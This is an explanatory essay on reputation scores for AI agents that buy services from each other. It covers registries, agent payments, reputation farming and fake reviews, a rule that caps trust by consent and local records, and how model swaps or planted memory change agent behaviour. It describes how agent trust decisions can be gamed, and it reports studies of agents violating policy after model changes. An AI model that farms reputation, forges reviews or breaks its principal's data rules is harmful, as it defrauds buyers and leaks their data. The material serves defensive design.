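# Advisory reputation among AI agents and the problem of reputation farming

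## Trust, reputation and registries for AI agents

Reputation systems for AI agents collect reports about how agents have behaved and turn them into scores that strangers can consult. Online marketplaces have rated human sellers this way for decades. With agents, the reader of the score is often also a program. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes markets in which such programs already choose and pay providers without a human reviewing each one.

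A travel company's booking agent is arranging a stay for a group of foreign guests. By evening, it needs their itinerary and a sheet of medical and dietary notes translated into Portuguese. It finds a translation agent that nobody at the company has dealt with. The translation agent quotes $60, payable in advance, and has a public score of 96 out of 100 from 41 reviews. The booking agent must decide whether to pay, how much to pay before it sees any work, and whether to send the medical notes or only the itinerary.

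An *agent* here is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts for someone with tools, money or data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines such agents by a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again. Through this loop, a booking agent can go from "the guests arrive on Thursday" to making a payment that no person specified. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory, permissions and contacts. The translation agent may run as hundreds of instances, and the one that takes this job may never have interacted with any of the 41 reviewers.

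An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. The booking agent's principal is the travel company. The translation agent's principal is its operator, whom the booking agent may be unable to identify. The booking agent is the *relying party* because it has to decide how far to trust the translation agent. Its *local record*, what it has itself observed of the translation agent, is empty. The 96 is a *reputation score*, a summary of what others report. The travel company's *exposure* is the value it can lose if the translation agent cheats, which is $60 plus any harm that follows if the medical notes leak. The 41 reviewers may be *Sybil identities*, many identities that one party controls and that pass as independent, in which case the 96 reflects only the operator's rating of its own agent.

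### Identity, authorisation and trust

Talk of "trusted agents" tends to run together who an agent is, what it may do and how it is likely to behave.

Identity is the easiest of these for software to check. The translation agent signs a message with the private key for its public listing, which lets the booking agent verify that it is dealing with the holder of that listing, but the signature doesn't show who the holder is. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that owners' claims to agent addresses are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none.

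Authorisation concerns what a principal has permitted. The travel company may have approved purchases of up to $200 and ruled out the release of medical data. That is its *consent limit*, the most it has authorised, regardless of any score. Google's AP2 standard, for example, lets a seller verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Such a limit holds only where the software enforces it, which it often does not. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 377 problem reports from projects that connect agents to blockchains. The largest group, with 118 reports, concerned missing security controls. One of these reports described a tool that would run any system command an agent passed to it.

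Trust is an expectation about how an agent will behave, and verifying the agent's identity and authorisation does not show whether that expectation is justified. A fraudster can hold a valid key for years. A payment that the company fully approved can still go to a seller that returns gibberish. Permission to open the itinerary file determines what the translation agent may read, but not what it will do with the contents.

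### Why agents consult outside reports

The question is manageable inside one company, because a single organisation governs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Reid and colleagues contrast this with "federated governance", where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with "open environments", where agents meet over public infrastructure that has no central authority. The translation purchase happens in an open environment, so the buyer has no shared rules to appeal to and may not know whom to name in a complaint.

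An agent can normally learn from experience whether to trust another, but at a first meeting its only evidence of the other's behaviour is what third parties report. First meetings are common in an open market. In 30 days of payments over one agent-payment system, Jin and colleagues found 84,314 distinct sellers and 16,892 distinct buyers, about five sellers for every buyer.

An agent may not need outside reputation scores for long, because it can soon judge a repeat partner from its own observations. To build a test network, the AgentValve study filtered a set of Ethereum transfers. Of the 12,527 it kept, 10,899 (87%) followed an earlier transfer between the same two owners in the same direction. The market is young and the sample is small, but if agent commerce follows this pattern, outside scores matter mainly for the remaining 13%. Small purchases also make it easier to gather observations,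 because a buyer who doubts a five-cent service can try it. Limiting the risk is harder when the agent has to share data. A booking agent can buy one page of translation to test the quality, but it cannot take back medical notes once it has sent them.

### The protocols, and where the score enters

Four pieces of infrastructure carry a purchase like this one.

- A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, lets agents authenticate each other, advertise their skills on a machine-readable card, exchange messages and follow a task to completion.
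- MCP, the Model Context Protocol, gives an agent a uniform way to find and call outside tools.
- x402 makes payment part of an ordinary web request.
- An agent registry gives each agent a lasting public identifier and usually a place where others can post feedback about it.

The best-known registry standard is *ERC-8004*, written for the Ethereum blockchain. In the original draft, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote that A2A operates within organisational boundaries and assumes that the two agents trust each other. They proposed adding a layer to A2A for agents with no earlier relationship. In Ethereum's later text of the standard, one registration file can point to an agent's A2A card, its MCP address and its wallets.

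During discovery, the booking agent searches a registry or catalogue for translation services and reads their cards, then chooses one. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places the reputation check at the point of choice, after the parties have verified identities and before they negotiate terms and divide responsibilities. The paper also warns against a single global score, because an agent's conduct can differ from one kind of work to another. For example, the translation agent might have earned its score of 96 by answering weather queries.

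The booking agent then pays through x402. It requests the translation, and the seller's server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The booking agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary, the facilitator, verifies the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network fee. As Hodge observes, no person approves anything between the signature and the transfer, so there is no point at which to add a confirmation step or a review queue. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which traced x402 payments across two blockchains, reports that the facilitator does not return funds either. If the translation never arrives, the buyer can lose the whole $60.

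Finally, the booking agent posts a rating as feedback, which becomes part of what the next buyer reads. The seller's score therefore affects whether buyers choose it and possibly how much they pay, and each finished job can change that score. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services to do the scoring outside the blockchain, so two services can calculate different scores from the same feedback.

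### How much agent commerce there is

The AgentValve study reports over 160 million agent payments through x402 in the year before June 2026, and over 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. It also reports that more than 100 technology companies support A2A. Other counts of x402 payments differ by more than their dates can explain. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower figure after adjustment, while Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, cites a count by the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic.

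| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentValve) | Year before June 2026 | Over 160 million | – |
| Visa | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, by a coarser rule | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
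| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ishtiaque, from Chainalysis | Base, to the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | – |

The figures in these rows cannot all follow the same counting rule. Ling and colleagues' total for Base up to June and Jin and colleagues' figure for a single later month add up to more than 148 million, which is already above the Chainalysis figure for the end of September. Anyone counting has to decide which transfers belong to x402, because the web exchange that would identify them is not recorded on the blockchain.

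A more serious doubt is whether the payments are purchases at all. Ling and colleagues traced the funds behind each payment on Base and found that 21.20% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the funds circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.78% moved between wallets they could link to one another, for instance through a shared source of funds. These linked payments may not be fraudulent, because a company that holds wallets for many customers leaves the same pattern, but they are not evidence of independent buyers. The remaining 15.02% reached a party outside any cluster the researchers could identify. Of the $44.1 million, $187,861 demonstrably went to a service listed by name in the main catalogue.

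Hodge estimated how much of the trade comes from agents. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million of likely commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. His test treats varied prices as a sign of an agent, so it may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service, as he acknowledges. Even at the upper end of his estimate, agents spend little money on this system, however many payments they make.

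On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities registered under ERC-8004 and 527,270 feedback records. The difference between that identity count and October's figure of 550,000 could reflect fast growth, a wider definition or both. Feedback is also very uneven. BNB Smart Chain, the network with the most registered agents, had about one feedback record for every twenty agents, so most agents there had no score that a stranger could read.

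Ling and colleagues call the payment count a Goodhart metric, a measure that people inflate once they stand to gain from it. Faking payments costs almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees, which came to only about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. Fake payments can also support fake reviews, even if every review requires proof of payment, because the proof doesn't show that the money left the reviewer's control.

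### A score as gate and a score as advice

Suppose the booking agent follows the rule "above 90, pay". A score of 96 would release the $60, but it would also release $6,000 if that were the quote, because the rule doesn't depend on the amount. Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentValve* that converting a global score directly into a payment decision can put any amount of the buyer's money at risk, since the reputation system itself sets no limit on the loss.

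The company could instead treat the score as advice. It might decide that no agent without a local record receives more than $10 in advance, and that medical data never leaves the company. Within those limits, the booking agent might commit the full $10 on two pages of the itinerary if the score is 96, and commit $2 or look elsewhere if it is 60. The score influences *starting trust*, which is what a relying party allows an agent before it has any local record of that agent. The next section gives a formula for this influence. *Advisory reputation* describes an arrangement in which a score may inform starting trust, but even a high score cannot raise trust above the limits that the local record and the principal's consent set. It is not an established term.

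Under this arrangement, even an honest and excellent translation agent cannot win the whole job on its past record, and the booking agent may miss its deadline while it buys the work in pieces. For trivial purchases, a gate is simpler and does little harm. The ERC-8004 draft called for security proportional to the value at risk, on a scale from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. A gate with a firm spending cap comes close to treating the score as advice, because the two uses differ in whether the score can raise the amount at stake.

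A score that persuades buyers to pay in advance is worth faking. Citing measurements of working registries by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Zhang and colleagues report that one top-rated review lifts the median rated agent's score past 90, for a median fee of at most 5.5 cents. If a buyer pays $60 in advance to an agent with that score, the forger takes in about a thousand times the fee. The fee stays the same even if a hundred buyers apply the same rule. An operator can also reach the threshold without forging anything, by doing honest work on one-cent jobs until a $60 job comes along. Both routes are *reputation farming*, which means building a good score in order to exploit the trust it brings. The $10 ceiling on advance payments to an unknown agent limits what any one buyer can lose, but farming remains profitable because $10 from each of a hundred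 buyers is still far more than a few cents.

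## How an outside score can set starting trust without raising the limit

The $10 ceiling in the translation example was a number that the travel company picked by hand, and it would stay at $10 however often the translation agent delivered good work. A better rule lets the ceiling rise with the buyer's own experience and still makes some use of the outside score. One way to write such a rule, as an illustration, is

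T = min(C, U(D), h(r, D))

T is the working trust, the most, in dollars, that the relying party will have at risk with the other agent at any one time. C is the consent limit. D is the local record, and U(D) is the limit the other agent has earned so far through that record. The last term, h(r, D), is the amount the relying party considers reasonable after using the outside score r and the local record to estimate the agent's reliability. Scores here run from 0 to 1, so the translation agent's 96 becomes 0.96.

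T is the minimum of several numbers, including C and U(D), so it cannot exceed either of them. Because r appears in neither C nor U(D), no value of r, honest or forged, can raise T above either one.

### The rule in dollars

Suppose a larger travel company lets its booking agent commit up to $500 to one supplier. The company allows $20 for a supplier with no local record and adds $4 for every job the supplier completes properly. If the supplier fails a job, the company drops that supplier's limit to zero until an employee has looked into the failure.

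| Supplier | C | U(D) | h(r, D) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a score of 0.3, or with no score | $500 | $20 | $5 | $5 |
| Stranger with a score of 0.95 | $500 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Stranger with a forged score of 1.0 | $500 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Score of 0.95 and ten good local jobs | $500 | $60 | $100 | $60 |
| The same supplier, after the company cuts its consent limit | $30 | $60 | $100 | $30 |

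Here, a good score lets a stranger start at $20 instead of $5. The forged 1.0 gives no advantage over the 0.95. After ten good jobs the company can advance $60, and that increase is based entirely on its own agent's observations.

The guarantee depends on how the company implements the rule. If its software copies registry reviews into the same database as its own observations, U(D) starts to depend on r, and a forger can raise U(D). The software also has to count all outstanding advances, since three $20 advances before any delivery put $60 at risk. T applies to each identity separately, so five strangers under one operator could take $100, and the company also needs a total budget for strangers. The rule doesn't stop an operator from doing ten small jobs honestly to keep the $60 advance on the eleventh, but it limits the loss to what the local record allows.

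### Turning reports into an estimate

To calculate h, the company needs an estimate of reliability. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a widely used method, which takes its name from the beta distribution in statistics. If an agent has some number of good and bad reports, the estimated chance that its next job goes well is

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Seven good reports and one bad give (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. With no reports, the estimate is 0.5. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every level of reliability is equally likely, and they prevent a single good report from producing a perfect estimate.

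To combine reports from several sources, a system adds up the counts. A half-satisfied buyer can report 0.5 good and 0.5 bad, and the system can give large transactions more weight, so that a hundred one-cent jobs do not outweigh one $60 job. Adding the counts this way assumes that reports are independent and that nobody counts the same one twice. Jøsang and Ismail also assumed that agents cannot change identity. They knew real markets fell far short of this, and their paper describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first.

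The booking agent can treat outside reports as a *prior*, an estimate it holds before making its own observations and then updates. If a supplier has 10,000 outside reports, 95% of them good, the prior is so large that ten failures in a row with the company would barely change the estimate. To prevent this, the agent can keep the proportion of good reports but reduce the total weight of all the reports to that of four observations, so 9,500 good and 500 bad become 3.8 good and 0.2 bad.

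| Weight of the outside reports | Estimate at first meeting | After ten local failures | Local failures needed to reach 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 9,000 |
| Capped at 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 4 |

The cap discards information. Under it, a supplier with 10,000 reports is rated the same as one with four reports in the same proportion. If the 10,000 reports are honest, 0.95 is a much better estimate than 0.80. But the buyer usually can't tell whether they are honest, and if they are false, the cap lets it find out after four bad jobs.

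Jøsang and Ismail's method of forgetting old reports also limits the total weight, but it is a poor substitute. If each report counts for three quarters as much as the one after it, the total can never exceed four. The most recent four reports then carry about 68% of that weight, so a forger can control most of the score by posting the last four.

### Why a cap on the reports is not enough

The company still has to convert the estimate into a dollar amount. In the example, it allows $5 for an estimate of up to 0.5, $15 up to 0.7, $40 up to 0.9 and $100 above that. A stranger with a forged score of 1.0 has a capped estimate of 0.83 and is allowed $40, twice what the company wants to risk on a stranger. The cap reduces the forged score's effect on the estimate but doesn't limit the dollar amount, and a different conversion table might have allowed $400.

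A company can also easily apply the cap to each registry instead of to their combined weight. Suppose it consults ten registries and gives each a weight of four. Ten matching scores of 0.95 then count as 40 observations, the estimate rises to 0.93, and h permits $100. After ten local failures, the estimate is 0.75, and h still permits $40. With the minimum in place, the stranger would have received $20, and the first failure would have cut that to nothing. U(D) should therefore remain a separate safeguard, since it holds even when the estimate is badly designed or uses bad data. The estimate is still useful for choosing between strangers, because U(D) treats them all alike.

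### When to ask others, and how far to believe them

A fixed weight of four treats every source of reports the same. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes how an agent can learn whose reports to believe. The agent first uses the Beta formula to estimate a partner's reliability from its own dealings with them. It then calculates its confidence, the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of that estimate. It asks other agents only if its confidence is below a set minimum. Once it has enough experience of its own, the risk of a misleading answer may outweigh any small gain in accuracy from asking.

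When a source reports a reliability, the agent checks how similar reports from that source turned out. It sorts reports into five bands, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. If the source reports 0.95, the agent looks up the source's earlier reports in the top band and counts how many of its own dealings afterwards succeeded and how many failed. From those counts it calculates the probability that the true success rate lies in that band. This probability is the source's accuracy, and the lower it is, the further the agent moves the report towards one that carries no information.

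The adjustment shrinks inflated counts the most. Under the paper's formulas, a report of 95 good jobs and 5 bad ones from a source with an accuracy of 0.5 counts as about 4.2 good and 1.0 bad. If the same source claims 9,500 good and 500 bad, the report counts as about 5.1 good and 1.3 bad, so multiplying the claim by a hundred adds little more than one observation. Without such an adjustment, one source can outweigh all the others. In an example from the paper, a report of about 10,000 dealings, half of them good, lowers an estimate from 0.66 to 0.51.

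Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 sources of reports and 101 providers, whose reliability ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Lying sources inverted the truth, reporting a provider with a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta system that assumes most sources are honest and discards reports far from the average. When none or half of the sources lied, both methods beat a buyer who always guessed 0.5. When all of them lied, both did worse than that buyer, though TRAVOS did less badly and improved with experience. The Beta version did slightly better than TRAVOS when every source was inaccurate but not lying and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings with each.

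When half the sources lied and a buyer had only ten past dealings with each source, a buyer that combined reports with its own experience did worse for a time than one that used its own experience alone. The effect disappeared at twenty dealings. This bears on the case for limits, because outside reports can make a buyer's judgement worse in the early period when it has most reason to ask for them.

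The simulated liars always lied, which made them easy to learn about. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour doesn't change, so after a source has reported accurately for months, the one lie that matters gets nearly full weight. TRAVOS also discounts each source separately, so many weak sources can still add up. A source with no history has an accuracy of 0.2, and its claim of 9,500 good jobs and 500 bad counts as only about 1.1 good and 0.4 bad. A thousand such sources produce an estimate of about 0.71, with very high confidence. Under the example's conversion table, that estimate would release $40 to a stranger, and only the hard limit would reduce it to $20.

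### Consent as permission that no score enlarges

The limit U(D) reflects what the company has learned about a supplier, while C reflects what it has agreed to. The difference matters most for things that aren't money. The travel company's ban on releasing medical notes amounts to a consent limit of zero. Only the principal can change that limit, by giving a new permission, even if the supplier has done a thousand good local jobs.

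Computer security has long treated permission this way. In a capability system, a program can act only if it holds a token for that action, and it cannot pass on more authority than it has. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, are a well-known example. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, such as "purchases under $200" or "until Friday", but cannot remove one, because each restriction feeds into a chained cryptographic signature. The booking agent could add "translation only" to its token and pass it to a helper agent, which could restrict the token further but not widen it.

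Narrowing each token does not by itself limit total spending. If the booking agent gives two helpers each a copy of a $200 permission, they can spend $400 between them unless something tracks their combined spending. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a proposed protocol for trust between agents, addresses this with budget splitting. Its delegation rules also limit a delegated permission's scope, how long it lasts and how many times it can be passed on again, and they let the delegating agent revoke it on its own.

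### What draft agent protocols specify

Several recent proposals contain parts of the advisory rule, but none described here contains all of it. The Value-Context Protocol (VCP), a scheme for carrying a user's preferences and rules between AI systems, comes close to the part about consent. VCP's *Core concepts* describes a draft layer that would check each economic action against the principal's mandate beforehand. The protocol's current software kit does not implement this layer, and the page gives no rule for reputation scores. VCP does apply the same structure elsewhere, where a user's mood or hurry may change how an assistant phrases its answer but never relaxes a safety rule. According to VCP's *Informational notice* (2026), the protocol has no ratified release, its governance is interim, and no independent body controls it.

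Other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that it does not endorse. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) defines a trust score from 0 to 1 and treats it as one of several inputs to a decision. The draft deliberately fixes no relation between scores and authority, so a buyer could follow the advisory rule. But its list of common patterns includes accepting every request from an agent above a threshold, which is the gate that exposed the whole $60. The draft's firmest limit applies to agents whose organisation nobody has verified cryptographically. They must operate with restricted authority, even with a behaviour score of 0.85. Hood describes the text as an early working draft with placeholders.

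Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposed a cap on newcomers' trust that looks much like U(D). A new agent's trust stays at or below 0.5, or 0.65 if it has verified human backing, "regardless of attestation quality", until it completes a probation. However, the probation can end after two hours, and it consists of regular signals that the agent is running, tests, and favourable reports from three outside measuring services. Each relying party calculates trust locally, but uses evidence from others. An agent could therefore leave probation without doing any work for the buyer that now trusts it. The draft expired on 6 October 2026.

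### Bad scores and false accusations

The formula limits how far a score can raise trust but not how far it can lower it. Bad reports are worth counting because a warning about a cheat is often more useful than praise for an honest supplier, and cooperation seems to depend on someone acting on such warnings. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) found, in mathematical models of mixed populations, that artificial agents supported cooperation among people when they helped those with good reputations and refused those with bad ones. Agents that helped everyone encouraged people to defect.

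But once bad reports cost an agent money, its competitors gain by inventing them. Suppose the translation agent's 96 is a plain average of its 41 reviews. A rival would need 91 fake reviews with a score of zero to bring the average down to 30, and would pay about $5 for them if each cost the 5.5 cents that Zhang and colleagues cite for a top-rated review. The translation agent would then start at $5 instead of $20 with every new buyer that uses the example's rule. Genuine bad reviews may also be scarce. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research on eBay in which ratings were almost always positive and buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were strongly correlated. The correlation suggests that people return favours and retaliate, which may deter honest buyers, but not malicious competitors, from leaving bad reviews.

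One answer is to set a floor, so that outside reports can take away the advantage that a good score gave but can never push an agent below the level of a newcomer. The example already has this floor, since a supplier with a score of zero still gets a capped estimate of 0.17 and a starting trust of $5, the same as a supplier with no score. A real cheat can still take $5 from each new buyer, but where a new identity costs almost nothing, it could do that anyway by registering again. Hood's draft has no such floor. It recommends that new agents receive a score between 0.40 and 0.60 and that buyers treat a score of 0.00 much like a notice that the agent no longer exists. An agent with a score of 0.30 would then do better to register again as a new agent, and a false accusation that lowered an honest agent's score to zero would shut it out altogether.

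The floor protects an agent's starting trust, but buyers that sort suppliers by score will still pass over an accused agent. Where identities are expensive or verified, the floor also gives known cheats more trust than they deserve. This is a reason for making an exception to the floor when an accusation comes with evidence. If the translation agent signed two contradictory statements about the same job, any buyer can verify both signatures without trusting the accuser. Many complaints can't be proved this way. A signed receipt can show that a buyer paid, but not that the translation was bad, and it is difficult to prove that a file never arrived.

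Designs for shared warning lists must handle the same problem. *ERC-8259*, a draft for a registry of agent threats posted on Ethereum's discussion forum, lists false threat reports among its main attack surfaces. The mitigations under discussion include requiring several signers for critical updates, taking a deposit from misbehaving agents, and limiting how much a score can change in each period. This last measure gives the accused time to respond, but it also lets a real thief continue for longer.

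### The cost to agents with a real record

The main objection to the advisory rule is that it treats excellent agents badly. A translation agent that has done 10,000 honest jobs starts at $20 with every new buyer, the same as a forger with a perfect score. Each new buyer needs ten good jobs from the agent before it will advance $60. Buyers therefore have a reason to stay with suppliers they already know, which makes it harder for a better agent to win business. The rule also weakens the incentive to improve, which reputation systems exist to create. In the example, every score above 0.8 produces the same $20, so a supplier gains no starting trust by improving from 0.85 to 0.99.

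Dividing the work partly solves this problem. The $60 translation could be split into batches of $20, $24 and $16, since each accepted batch raises the limit by $4. Software can exchange three batches in minutes. But the booking agent has to be able to judge each batch, and many services can't be divided. In those cases the company can hold the payment until delivery, or an employee can check the supplier's references and sign a contract that sets a higher limit. That gives up some of the speed the company used an agent for. At least the problem arises mostly at first meetings, which were a small minority of the transfers that Zhang and colleagues examined.

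A higher ceiling for well-rated strangers pays only if few of them cheat. Suppose the company earns ten cents on every dollar it advances to an honest supplier and loses every dollar it advances to a cheat. Raising the ceiling from $20 to $60 then pays only if fewer than one in eleven well-rated strangers are cheats. The company might observe a lower rate, raise the ceiling and still lose money, because the higher ceiling triples what a cheat can steal with a forged score and so attracts more forgers. The case for a higher ceiling is strongest in markets where something besides the score keeps cheats out, such as verified identities and contracts that a court will enforce, and weak on an open registry where a review costs a few cents.

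### Whether shared reputation helps language-model agents cooperate

If outside reputation greatly improves how agents behave, limiting its influence does more harm than delaying a few sales. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines the question in theory and then with language models. In its basic game, one agent can give up an amount c to provide another with a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. If only the two participants see what happened, self-interested agents have no reason to help. When everyone sees the history, or recipients truthfully broadcast it as gossip, cooperation can last if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. If c is 1 and b is 4, valuing the next round a quarter as much is enough. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because universal refusal is also stable. If all recipients send false reports, cooperation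 collapses.

Without gossip, the language models mostly followed the theory. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini did so 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that public gossip consistently raised cooperation across eight models, and that agents resisted false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. Good-or-bad labels could not fully replace written comments, which suggests that a single number like 96 loses useful information. Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning models were more sensitive to incentives and cooperated only when a future reputation made it worthwhile.

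*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of gossip from that of direct experience. In its system, RepuNet, agents form opinions of each other after every encounter, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. Twenty agents using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, went through five runs each of a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game.

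| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputation from direct encounters only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The figures are rates of cooperation over the last five rounds. Removing gossip lowered them by two to four percentage points, while removing everything made cooperation collapse. In this setting, cooperation therefore depended almost entirely on what agents remembered from their own encounters. This result supports local records, but the setting also favoured them, because a group of 20 agents that keeps meeting soon has first-hand knowledge of most of its members. In the game that Zhu and colleagues analysed, pairs never meet again, so only outside reports can sustain cooperation. Open agent markets include both repeated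 and one-time encounters. The baseline was also weak, because agents without RepuNet had no way to evaluate each other.

Relying on private judgement also has a drawback. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work from 2018 in which well-known rules for reputation-based cooperation became unstable once agents' observations differed. According to Pires, this happens because an agent that sees another refuse to help cannot tell whether the refusal exploits an honest partner or punishes a cheat, so it may punish the punisher. Shared reports reduce such disagreements, which is a reason to keep them as advice even when they cannot raise a limit.

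RepuNet has a rule of this kind. An agent that hears gossip about a partner can use it to end the relationship, but it cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met, however positive the gossip. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so most of it could not create new ties, yet cooperation still reached 85%. RepuNet stores each reputation under an agent's name and ID, and the same 20 agents took part throughout, so a reputation always described the agent that had earned it.

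## What a score describes when agents can be copied, changed, sold or replaced

The translation agent's score of 96 summarises 41 past jobs, but the software that did those jobs may no longer be running. Since the last review, the agent's operator may have switched to a cheaper model or sold the public listing, along with its score, to someone else. In an open market, a score's predictive value depends on what has stayed the same since the reviews.

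### Four things a score can describe

A score can describe an instance, a configuration, an operator or an address. A *configuration* is the model, prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), tools, permissions and memory that together determine how an agent behaves. An *address* is the public identifier or cryptographic key that others use to find and pay the agent.

| A score for | What a good record suggests | What breaks the link |
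|---|---|---|
| An instance | This running copy will keep doing similar work well | The operator shuts it down, or someone plants false entries in its memory |
| A configuration | Other copies with the same set-up will do about as well on similar work | A model update, a rewritten prompt, a compromised tool or different permissions |
| An operator | The business chooses and supervises its agents well, and has future sales to lose | New owners, or a plan to cheat and close down |
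| An address | Little on its own, since anyone who holds the key can use it | A sale or theft of the key, or any change to the agent behind it |

Some of these changes don't show in the agent's ordinary work. A copy of the translation agent that can also send email may translate as well as the reviewed copies but, unlike them, it can leak the medical notes. If an attacker takes over an online glossary that the agent consults, the agent's translations can change even though its model and prompt stay the same.

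ERC-8004 attaches feedback to an address. In the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent's identifier is a token that its owner can transfer like a digital collectible. The owner can also replace the file that describes the agent's services. According to documentation from QuickNode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, the performance history goes with the token when an agent is sold, but the registry clears the wallet that acted for the agent so the new owner can't inherit the old operator's signing authority. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) separates this protocol identity from the economic identity of the party behind it, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity on the blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. With such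 a record, the booking agent could at least see which of these had changed since the reviews were written.

### How much a changed configuration matters

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, replaced the model running an agent but kept the agent's persona, memories and instructions the same. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. Then they gave it a multiple-choice case from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its answer. The agent promised strong compliance in all 5,760 runs. After the challenge, it chose a compliant option in 97.1% of runs with Gemma 4, 94.5% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 93.8% with GLM-5.3 Flash.

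Replacing DeepSeek with GLM made no more difference than rerunning the same model. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by only 3.3 points, but that more than doubled the violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely distinguishable from zero, and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for comparing several pairs. Asking the agent whether it still followed the rules provided no useful information. On this one benchmark, an agent's record with one model was a fair guide to its behavior with the next, though a small drop in a high compliance score could mean a large relative rise in violations.

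Undoing a change to an agent may not restore its old behaviour. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the experimenter gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the cautious original. The agent did not return to its earlier behaviour while it kept those memories. The test was small, but it is a reason to count memory as part of the configuration.

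Neither experiment involved an operator who wanted to cheat. Such an operator can replace a good translator with a program that returns gibberish, so results from honest model changes don't show how large the harm could be.

### Why many copies are not many witnesses

Since hundreds of instances of the translation agent can work at once, it can collect reviews quickly. The reviews look like a large sample, but they all concern one configuration. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured how much copies of a model have in common. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. If one copy of a model overestimated a quantity, its other copies usually did too. The number of independent answers that N answers are worth is

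N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two answers' errors across the questions. For copies of the same model, the median ρ was 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, and thirty were worth about 1.7.

Those values come from small models and estimation questions and may be quite different for translation, but the same problem can still arise. If the model behind the translation agent confuses the Portuguese names of two medicines, nearly all its copies will make the same mistake, and 41 good reviews from buyers who never sent a medical text won't reveal it. Reviews of 41 different documents are a much better sample than 41 reviews of one document, but one bad update can make them all obsolete.

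Reviewers can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If the 41 buyers checked their translations with the model that produced them, they could all honestly approve the same mistake.

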